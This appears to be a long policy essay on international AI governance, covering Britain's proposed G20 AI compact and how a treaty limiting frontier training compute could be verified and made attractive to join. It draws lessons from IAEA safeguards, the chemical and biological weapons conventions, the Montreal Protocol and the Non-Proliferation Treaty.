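Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) places the summit in Manchester.

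The G20 is a sensible size for the task. It includes the United States, China and the EU, as well as large developing countries such as India and Brazil, and it is about a tenth the size of the UN. The British government set out four aims on 30 November in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
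- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

Few governments would object to these aims, so the Compact's value depends on what Britain adds to them. The AI Security Institute is due to propose international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Standards are a good place to start because states can adopt them one at a time, but a standard for testing a model leaves open what a government should do when the model fails.

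The American position is a larger obstacle. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Two days later, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" and support international cooperation only if it is voluntary. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that all 20 countries had agreed. Britain therefore has about a year to persuade the same governments to go well beyond a text they have just accepted.

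Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to the plan, which its title calls a "coalition of the willing". If Britain settled for such a coalition, it could get a more detailed text sooner, but without the United States or China the signatories would mostly be limiting models that they do not build. Britain may also struggle to convince China that it is neutral, since Britain is a close American ally and its institute tests Chinese models jointly with the American one.

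### Whether the forums compete or divide the work

A contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, published by the Central European research institute CEIAS, argues that WAICO competes directly for influence with Europe's rights-based approach, and regards Serbia's membership as a warning. Several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise feared that WAICO and Pax Silica would together split AI governance into American and Chinese camps. Rival forums also let a government choose the one with the weakest rules, and small countries cannot send experts to all of them.

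Overlapping agreements can unintentionally undermine one another, but overlap is not always a problem. *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* cites research showing that trade and patent rules have harmed public health, and other work on how environmental treaties, such as the one on mercury, have contributed to public health.

One argument for dividing work among the forums is that they already do different things. WAICO promises developing countries access to AI and training, the Council of Europe deals with human rights, and the OECD collects companies' reports. Membership overlaps more than the rhetoric suggests. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the WAICO agreement in July, weeks after joining Pax Silica. Countries that need affordable models and training have good reason to take them from both sides. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*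 (Stan, 2026) counts ten African countries among WAICO's 29 founding members. Some participants in the same discussion dismissed WAICO as an exercise in optics, with no Western members and, wrongly, few African ones. One speaker thought the UN could coordinate existing bodies without writing new rules.

On access, testing and the protection of children, the forums are better described as dividing the work than as competing, because a second forum mostly helps and does little harm. That description does not fit limits on the most capable models, which no forum has taken responsibility for setting. The United States opposes new oversight bodies, WAICO has no leading American developer within its reach, and the UN cannot act without both the United States and China. Competition could make limits even harder to agree on if each camp treats restraint as a concession to the other. Merging the forums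 would not help, because Washington and Beijing would still need to reach an agreement, which any of the forums could then record and extend.

### Signs that a forum is failing

A failing forum usually keeps meeting, and officials describe each meeting as a success. To tell whether a forum is working, outsiders have to look at who came and what they signed.

High attendance is a poor sign of success, because governments are most willing to attend when a meeting will require nothing of them. The rank of the delegates is more informative. All 193 UN members could take part in the Geneva dialogue, but the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Who writes the final document also matters. A co-chairs' summary records what two diplomats heard, and no government has to defend it at home.

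The easiest way to detect vague wording is to ask what a named official or company would have to do differently the next day, and by when. A promise to report serious incidents within 72 hours passes this test, but a promise to keep AI "trustworthy" does not. Another clue is whether later documents mention the commitment. The G7 updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima process in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the June summit did not mention it, even though the heads of several AI companies attended.

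An agreement can fail to restrict leading states in two ways. They may refuse to sign, as the United States did in Paris, which at least shows that the text included something they objected to. Or they may sign after removing any provision that would have restricted them, which looks more successful but achieves less. The Manchester Compact could fail in either way. A stronger result would be a single commitment that both the United States and China accept and that is specific enough for developers to violate, such as a date by which independent experts must be able to test every new frontier model before its release.

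## Checking that the parties comply

Even when a commitment is specific enough to violate, someone still needs to check that the parties keep it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether they do, usually in four steps. Each party declares what it has and what it does with it. Cameras, seals or resident staff then monitor the declared sites. Inspectors visit to compare the declaration with what they find, and sometimes to look for anything undeclared. Finally, someone judges whether the evidence shows compliance, an honest mistake or a breach.

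Verification makes secret cheating riskier and lets honest states prove that they are honest. In the ten-state game, a state needed to be a little over 90 per cent sure of each of the others before it would hold back, and few governments are that sure of a rival on its word alone. Verification cannot force a state to comply, however, and what others do about a proven breach is a separate question.

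### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Almost all states without nuclear weapons have accepted safeguards on their nuclear material. Each state tells the IAEA how much material it holds, where the material is and how its plants are designed. The agency puts seals on containers and installs cameras in housings that would show any tampering. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the plant's records.

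To plan this work, the IAEA has to decide how large a loss matters. It uses a unit called the significant quantity, which it defines as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which is further from being usable in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they are larger than the amount that ends up in a bomb.

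The agency also has to decide how quickly it must detect a loss. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA gave the goals below for states where it had not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activities.

| Material | Time needed to turn it into metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in other unirradiated forms | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
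| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the goal is longer than a well-prepared state would need, so inspectors who met it could still arrive too late.

Inspectors usually check only a sample of the items at a plant. They choose a sample large enough to give them a 90 per cent chance of noticing that a significant quantity is missing if they want high assurance, or a 20 per cent chance if they can accept less. They usually keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent or lower, but a hundred tests of honest plants could still produce five alarms. A discrepancy is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself prove cheating.

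The significant quantity determines how much work the inspectors have. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that if the agency halved the plutonium figure to 4 kg, the amount the US Department of Energy uses, inspectors would have to come about twice as often. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures about eightfold. By Moore's reasoning, this would mean roughly eight times as many inspections for an agency that is already short of money. In 2023 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites and spent over 14,000 days on them, or about 11 days per site, according to figures from Nuclear Engineering International.

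### What safeguards missed in Iraq and lost in Iran

A state's declarations can be correct and still leave out a secret plant. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on sites that states had declared, and it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It then began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model for additional protocols, voluntary agreements that give inspectors more information and access to more places.

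If a state has an additional protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material, the IAEA can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the IAEA has reached this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others with additional protocols. Almost thirty years after the model protocol, the IAEA can therefore give its strongest assurance for only about half of the states that give it the widest access.

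Inspectors also depend on access. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined later that month, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. By then Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That is about ten significant quantities, and the agency aims to check such material every month.

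A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The system did alert other governments that something was wrong, since they know how much material is unaccounted for and that Iran is refusing access, but it can't show whether Iran is building a weapon.

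### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also relies on declarations and inspections. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical warfare agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched them destroy all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Inspectors also make routine visits to chemical plants.

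The convention created challenge inspections to deal with secret sites. Any member can demand an inspection at short notice, anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop it.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and it might face a challenge in return. Syria joined in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and then carried out further chemical attacks. Even then, other members relied on special investigations instead. The power to request a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but after almost thirty years without a request, the first one would look very hostile. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by making some surprise inspections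 routine and choosing the sites by lot, so that nobody has to make an accusation.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty but violated it with the secret programme that was already under way at the time of Asilomar and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little inside information until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

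Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. The claim about catching cheats has some merit. Chemical weapons are needed in tonnes to matter in war, but a laboratory can grow a large amount of a germ from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspectors therefore have no threshold quantity to check for, comparable to the 8 kg used for plutonium.

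### What inspectors could count in AI

Like germs, most of what goes into an AI model is hard to track, because anyone with access can copy weights, data and code in hours without removing anything from the original. Compute is the exception because it comes from physical chips, which makes it AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute suits regulators because they can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it.

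Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Three firms make the special memory these chips need. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip.

Inspectors need to know what the chips have been doing as well as where they are. Counting can reveal that plutonium is missing from a store, but it can't reveal that a chip has trained a forbidden model, because the chip is still in its rack afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three checks: that the declared work was as described and complied with the rules, that the chips in known data centres did no other work, and that there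 are no hidden data centres.

### The proposed layers

Baker and colleagues want several independent kinds of check, so that a party that cheated would have to defeat all of them. These are the main proposals from recent papers, with estimates of when each could be ready.

| Check | What it can show | State in late 2026 | Time until use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Partial company and export records | About a year for exports |
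| Data-centre inspection | Whether the chips are there | In use for export controls | Could start now |
| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | Prototype | About a year |
| Workload checks | What the chips were doing | Research, with some parts in use | Unknown |
| Metering built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | Designs | 5.5 to 8 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | In use in other fields | Could start now |

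A register would record each chip's path from the factory to the data centre. Nobody keeps one for the whole world, but Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who think about a million might remain unaccounted for after more work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that the American export control agency set up a register and sometimes ask an owner to deliver a randomly chosen chip to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace chips that fail, about nine in every 2,000 each year in one study, so removing one should cause little disruption.

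Inspectors can check a data centre by sampling its chips. If 1 per cent of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 230 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the data centre holds 20,000 chips or 200,000. Inspectors also have to check that the chips are real. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether equipment works and to confirm the identity of the staff who show them round.

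A chip can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip answers using a key that only it has, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away. Researchers have tried a simple version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. A network of such servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a small sum for this industry. People can interfere with the timing, and the method does not work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips.

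Checking what chips do is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recorder on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The recorder stores times and fingerprints for all the traffic. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data that does not reveal its contents. If inspectors later have doubts, the operator has to show that its declared work produces the same fingerprints. Inspectors could also repeat a randomly chosen part of a declared training run on chips they trust and compare the results.

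Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use, with 95 per cent accuracy in tests that Ansari cites. But nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. False alarms would also be a burden. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of permitted jobs, a data centre that ran 10,000 of them a month would have to explain 500.

The most informative check would be a tamper-resistant meter in every chip. Ansari cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to reach enough chips. If work started today, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters are designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. He also argues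 that meters only have to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, and don't have to be unbreakable.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. If 200 people know about a forbidden training run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows why this estimate is optimistic. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, but about fifteen years passed before Pasechnik defected, because the state chose the staff, watched them and punished disloyalty. Whistleblowers would probably be most useful in countries where they can speak to a journalist without going to prison, so they would expose some parties more than others.

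### How often inspectors would have to look

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP. In training, an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak speed. That is about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

These 2.9 million chip-days are the equivalent of a significant quantity, but inspectors have less time to react. Someone who diverts plutonium still has to make a bomb from it, while people can copy and use a model as soon as its training ends, so inspectors have to discover the run during those 29 days.

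Inspectors have to come unannounced, because a developer who knew the dates could pause the training run before each visit. Suppose they visit at random, on average once every T days, and any visit during the run exposes it. The chance that no visit falls within a run of D days is then e^(−D/T). The IAEA plans for a 90 per cent chance of detection where it wants high assurance. To match that, inspectors need the chance of missing the run to be 10 per cent, so T must equal D divided by 2.3. For a run of 29 days, that means a visit every 12.6 days on average.

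Newer chips and better training methods both shorten the run. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, now common in large data centres, perform about 9 × 10^14 useful operations per second if they also reach 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. They are faster still in less precise arithmetic. If developers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, the parties have to lower the agreement's limit to 10^25 operations to keep that model covered.

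| Chip and training method | Chip-days | Run on 100,000 chips | Average time between visits | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, present method | 2.9 million | 29 days | 12.6 days | 7,900 |
| Blackwell, present method | 1.3 million | 13 days | 5.6 days | 3,500 |
| H100, ten times more efficient | 290,000 | 2.9 days | 30 hours | 790 |
| Blackwell, ten times more efficient | 130,000 | 1.3 days | 13 hours | 350 |

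Inspectors who made a surprise visit every 13 hours would effectively be living on the site. An agreement covering the largest data centres would therefore need resident inspectors or sealed recorders that run continuously, and visiting inspectors would mainly check the recorders.

By the same arithmetic, the total number of visits depends on the number of chips, regardless of how many buildings they are in, because a data centre with half as many chips takes twice as long to finish a run and needs half as many visits. If all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count were as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to make about 5,900 visits a year, almost twice as many as the IAEA's checks in 2023. Governments that spend billions on AI could afford that. If training were ten times more efficient, inspectors would have to make 59,000 visits a year, and recorders would be the only practical option.

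### Would inspections expose secrets?

AI companies fear that inspectors would learn their methods or steal their model weights, and governments have the same fear about military work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access, a host facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. The equivalent for AI is to store fingerprints of data instead of the data itself, and to repeat parts of training runs on a small group of computers that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues think such methods could work, but they stress that many of the devices do not exist yet and that nobody has seriously tried to break them.

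Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a spying tool in the equipment. The two sides could build the equipment from published designs and each take apart randomly chosen copies before installing the rest.

The locations of chips may themselves be sensitive, because a register of them could also be used as a list of targets. After the attacks on Iran, governments will consider this before they declare anything. In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards impracticable. Parties to an AI agreement would probably want a promise that nobody will attack declared sites, but the IAEA's members passed resolutions against such attacks decades ago and these did not protect Iran's plants. The United States and China have less to lose from declaring sites, because each can already see most of the other's largest data centres by satellite.

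### Falling thresholds and hidden sites

The last column of the table matters most for secret data centres, which nobody visits. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s or equivalent, because it uses around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. These findings assume that the owner doesn't try to hide the site. If it does, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

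A secret site would need about 7,900 H100s to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, which is slightly too few for satellites to find reliably. A run of 10^25 would need only 790. Researchers' draft agreements set absolute limits anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27. A limit of 10^27 would be fairly easy to police with satellites, since a one-year run of that size would take 79,000 chips, but it would permit much more powerful models. A limit of 10^24 would cover far more models, but the operator of a secret site could break it within a year using a single container of chips.

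Koopmanschap and Barten reply that inspectors at the factories can stop new chips from reaching secret sites. Inspectors then only have to find chips that somebody hid before the agreement began, and those become slower relative to new ones every year. This is a good reason to start the register long before a treaty, since every unrecorded sale adds to the chips that inspectors will have to look for.

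Negotiators also need a way to keep the limit up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a panel of experts that would test new models on a broad set of tasks. When a model reached a given score with less computing than earlier ones had needed, the panel could lower the limit. Inspectors would then have more to do, as Moore predicts they would if the significant quantity were made smaller.

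The limit would fall more slowly if governments also restricted research into more efficient training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they could check compliance with such restrictions. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the field, both of which would help inspectors. But a ban on research would be much more intrusive than a limit on data centres. Inspectors will also learn less from watching the experts as AI takes over more of the research.

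### Capability gained after training and scattered computing

Developers can improve a finished model by training it further, connecting it to other software or letting it work longer on each answer. A limit on the first stage of training does not cover these improvements, so one of the draft agreements adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for later training. But a thousand H100s could perform that many operations in about three days, so only continuous records would reveal such training.

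Adding a rule about the model itself would be more practical. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agreement that requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. Inspectors would confirm that the tested model is the one in use and could require new tests after every major change. Such a rule covers improvements from any source, but it depends on the quality of the tests, and it comes too late if the danger lies in what a model does inside the company before release.

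A developer might also divide a training run among many small sites. This does not reduce the number of chip-days, so a register that adds up all the chips an owner controls could still show that the owner had enough for a forbidden run. Recorders at each site would show the traffic between sites. A run spread across ordinary graphics cards in homes and offices would be harder to detect, and new training methods are making such runs more feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. A register that did the same would miss such a run, while one that included them would have to cover millions of people who use their cards only for games.

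## Giving countries reasons to join and to comply

Inspectors can prove that a state has broken an agreement, but proof alone does that state little harm, and the agreement doesn't bind states that never joined. Negotiators therefore also have to make joining and complying worthwhile. They can penalise countries that stay out, pay countries to join, or create benefits that only members receive.

In the ten-state game, a state that holds back gives up 4 and gets back 1, so it needs slightly more than 3 in compensation to benefit from holding back. Suppose five rich states are already holding back and a poor one is not. Its restraint would be worth 5 to them in total, so they could pay it slightly more than 3 and still benefit. Two rich states would gain only 2 and would not make the offer. Even when payment would benefit the group, each rich state would prefer the others to pay, and a poor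 state that would have joined anyway has a reason to refuse until it is paid.

Benefits reserved for members, such as the shares of the catch under the fur seal treaty, can work just as well, but only if members can keep outsiders from getting them. The benefits of a recovering ozone layer cannot be restricted to members because they reach every country, including those that did nothing to protect it.

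Penalties and payments can both cause resentment. Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, list the drawbacks of each. Payments can turn poorer countries into clients and distort their priorities. Sanctions can hurt the most vulnerable people. Import bans affect only countries that trade with the ones imposing them, and they can violate trade law if they are meant to change another country's policies.

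### What a trade ban does to the ten-state game

Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each lost trading relationship lowers both sides' payoffs by 1. A state that joins when k others are already in loses 3 by holding back and another 9 − k in trade with the outsiders. If it stays out, it loses k in trade with the members. Its gain from joining is therefore −3 − (9 − k) + k, or 2k − 12. It breaks even when six others are in and gains 2 when seven are.

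| States already in | Result for each member | Result for each outsider | Gain to an outsider that joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | −12 |
| 3 | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | – | – |

The ban turns the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. No country wants to be the first to join, but once all have joined, none wants to leave. Between these outcomes there is a tipping point. If a treaty has only three members, they are much worse off than they would be without it, so they leave, but if it has seven, the remaining countries want to join too.

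Negotiators can get past the tipping point by having the treaty take effect only once eight states have ratified it, so early signatories risk nothing. Once eight are in, each gains 2 and would lose that by leaving, because the treaty would lapse. The ninth state then gains 4 by joining, and the tenth gains 6.

Harsher penalties have a limited effect. If a state loses 3 units for each lost trading partner instead of 1, joining is worthwhile once six others are in instead of seven. No trade ban of this kind, however harsh, can bring that number below five, because members lose trade too. If the loss is less than a third of a unit per partner, a state would do better to leave even a treaty that all ten have joined. A penalty that took 1 unit per member from each outsider and nothing from members would make joining worthwhile with only four others in.

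Such a one-sided penalty is hard to arrange because outsiders can retaliate. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on goods from countries outside it, and assumed those countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that this promise is not credible. They show that when outsiders can retaliate, linking trade to cooperation produces at best a coordination game, in which the players may still fail to cooperate.

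They also tested two ways of introducing the link in the laboratory. In one, a single player's vote was enough to make the whole group play the linked game. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point. Groups tried linking more often under the first rule, but under the second they coordinated successfully more often and players were better off overall.

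### How the Montreal Protocol used all three

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, at 1986 levels and to halve it by 1998. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, and enough had done so by the start of 1989.

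Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out the penalties for staying out of the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of those products from non-members. They would then consider doing the same for goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the restrictions were also meant to prevent companies from moving their factories to countries outside the treaty.

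A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so the penalty was for continuing to use CFCs rather than for staying out of the treaty.

The threat seems to have worked. The economist Ulrich Wagner, whom Barrett and Dannenberg cite, found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify, as the tipping model predicts. South Korea, whose manufacturers of refrigerators and air-conditioned cars stood to lose foreign customers, joined in 1992. Because nearly every country eventually joined, members rarely had to impose the ban.

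The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time to comply and, later, money. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person a year could meet each deadline ten years late. China and India still stayed out, because switching to substitutes would have been expensive and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In London in 1990, the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of complying, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

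Rich countries have since paid roughly $5 billion into the Fund. If a poorer country cannot comply because it received too little help, the treaty allows it to notify the other members, who then suspend any proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the matter.

Members can tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the poorer countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds all members, including those who voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive notice. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. Members used these two procedures to move from halving CFCs to banning them, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

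Within about a decade, the world's production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80 per cent. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly. The UN's weather agency reports that at its worst the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). A single year is weak evidence because the weather also affects the size of the hole.

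Not every country complied. Russia missed the 1996 deadline. Other members restricted its exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. In 2018, scientists reported from independent air measurements that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries declared almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. The campaign group EIA (2025) notes that the members' own reviews then found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions.

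### Whether the treaty or the chemical industry did the work

Sceptics think the Montreal Protocol solved an easy problem. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, and Sunstein (2007) argues that the same was true of other key countries. Many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. American consumers had already more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays in the 1970s, with little inconvenience. Resources' *The successful international response to stratospheric ozone depletion* adds that complying cost the United States about what its environmental agency had predicted.

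The largest producer of CFCs, the American company DuPont, also stood to gain from limits on them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, which had almost a quarter of the world's production capacity, came to support limits in 1986. The fall in aerosol sales had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had barely outpaced inflation for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them.

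But DuPont's history also shows why regulation was necessary. The company stopped paying for research on substitutes in the early 1980s because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while the cheap one was legal. Commercial interest explains why DuPont accepted limits, but its new products would have had almost no market without them.

Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested the common claim that substitutes for CFCs were ready before the Montreal Protocol. She counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 potential substitutes and compared them with those on molecules with similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. Few patents on the substitutes appeared before 1987, and their number was not growing. Patents then rose by 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second statistical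 method gave smaller increases, of about 135 and 180 per cent.

Patents on substitutes climbed gradually after the signing. This suggests that companies had not developed the substitutes secretly and waited to patent them, because patents should then have jumped once, soon after the signing. Chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but companies still had to find out whether the molecules were toxic and how to use them in existing equipment.

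This is strong evidence that the substitutes were not ready. It is weaker evidence that producing them required a treaty, because DuPont's managers expected strict American regulation anyway and might have responded to it in the same way. But an American law would not have bound European producers, whose governments had resisted controls, or the growing economies of China and India. The treaty probably made the most difference in these countries, through its trade rules and its Fund.

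Dugoua also offers an explanation of how a treaty that started close to what countries would have done alone could become so demanding. The first limits gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes, which made further cuts cheaper, so governments could then agree to them. AI developers have no equivalent substitute for capability, but a modest binding limit might encourage them to invest in things such as better safeguards or verification methods, which would make later limits easier to accept.

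### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies more on shared gains than on penalties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they agree to safeguards. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and are entitled to help from other members. All members, including the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

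Both parts of the offer have weaknesses. Peaceful nuclear technology can bring a country closer to a bomb. India and Pakistan, for example, both built weapons after receiving American help. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Some may have sought the assistance because they were already thinking about a bomb, but the finding still suggests that it is risky to reward restraint with the technology an agreement is supposed to control.

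Members also failed to keep the benefits to themselves. India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined, but in 2008, at American request, the main exporting countries allowed it to buy civilian nuclear fuel and equipment. This brought more of India's reactors under inspection, but it also gave a non-member much of what members had received for giving up nuclear weapons.

The NPT sets no deadline for disarmament and no penalty for failing to disarm. American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than in the 1980s, but New START, the last treaty that limited their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and China has been expanding its arsenal. The 2015 and 2022 NPT review conferences both ended without an agreed final document. A promise of future benefits is worth less once the states that want them have given up their bargaining power.

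North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, it announced that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The following year, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze lasted about eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. By then, the promised reactors were years behind schedule. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

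The payments delayed North Korea's programme but did not end it. The treaty also makes leaving easy, since a member can withdraw with three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state can therefore build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave. Several governments have proposed that states that withdraw lose the right to use equipment they obtained as members, but the treaty contains no such rule.

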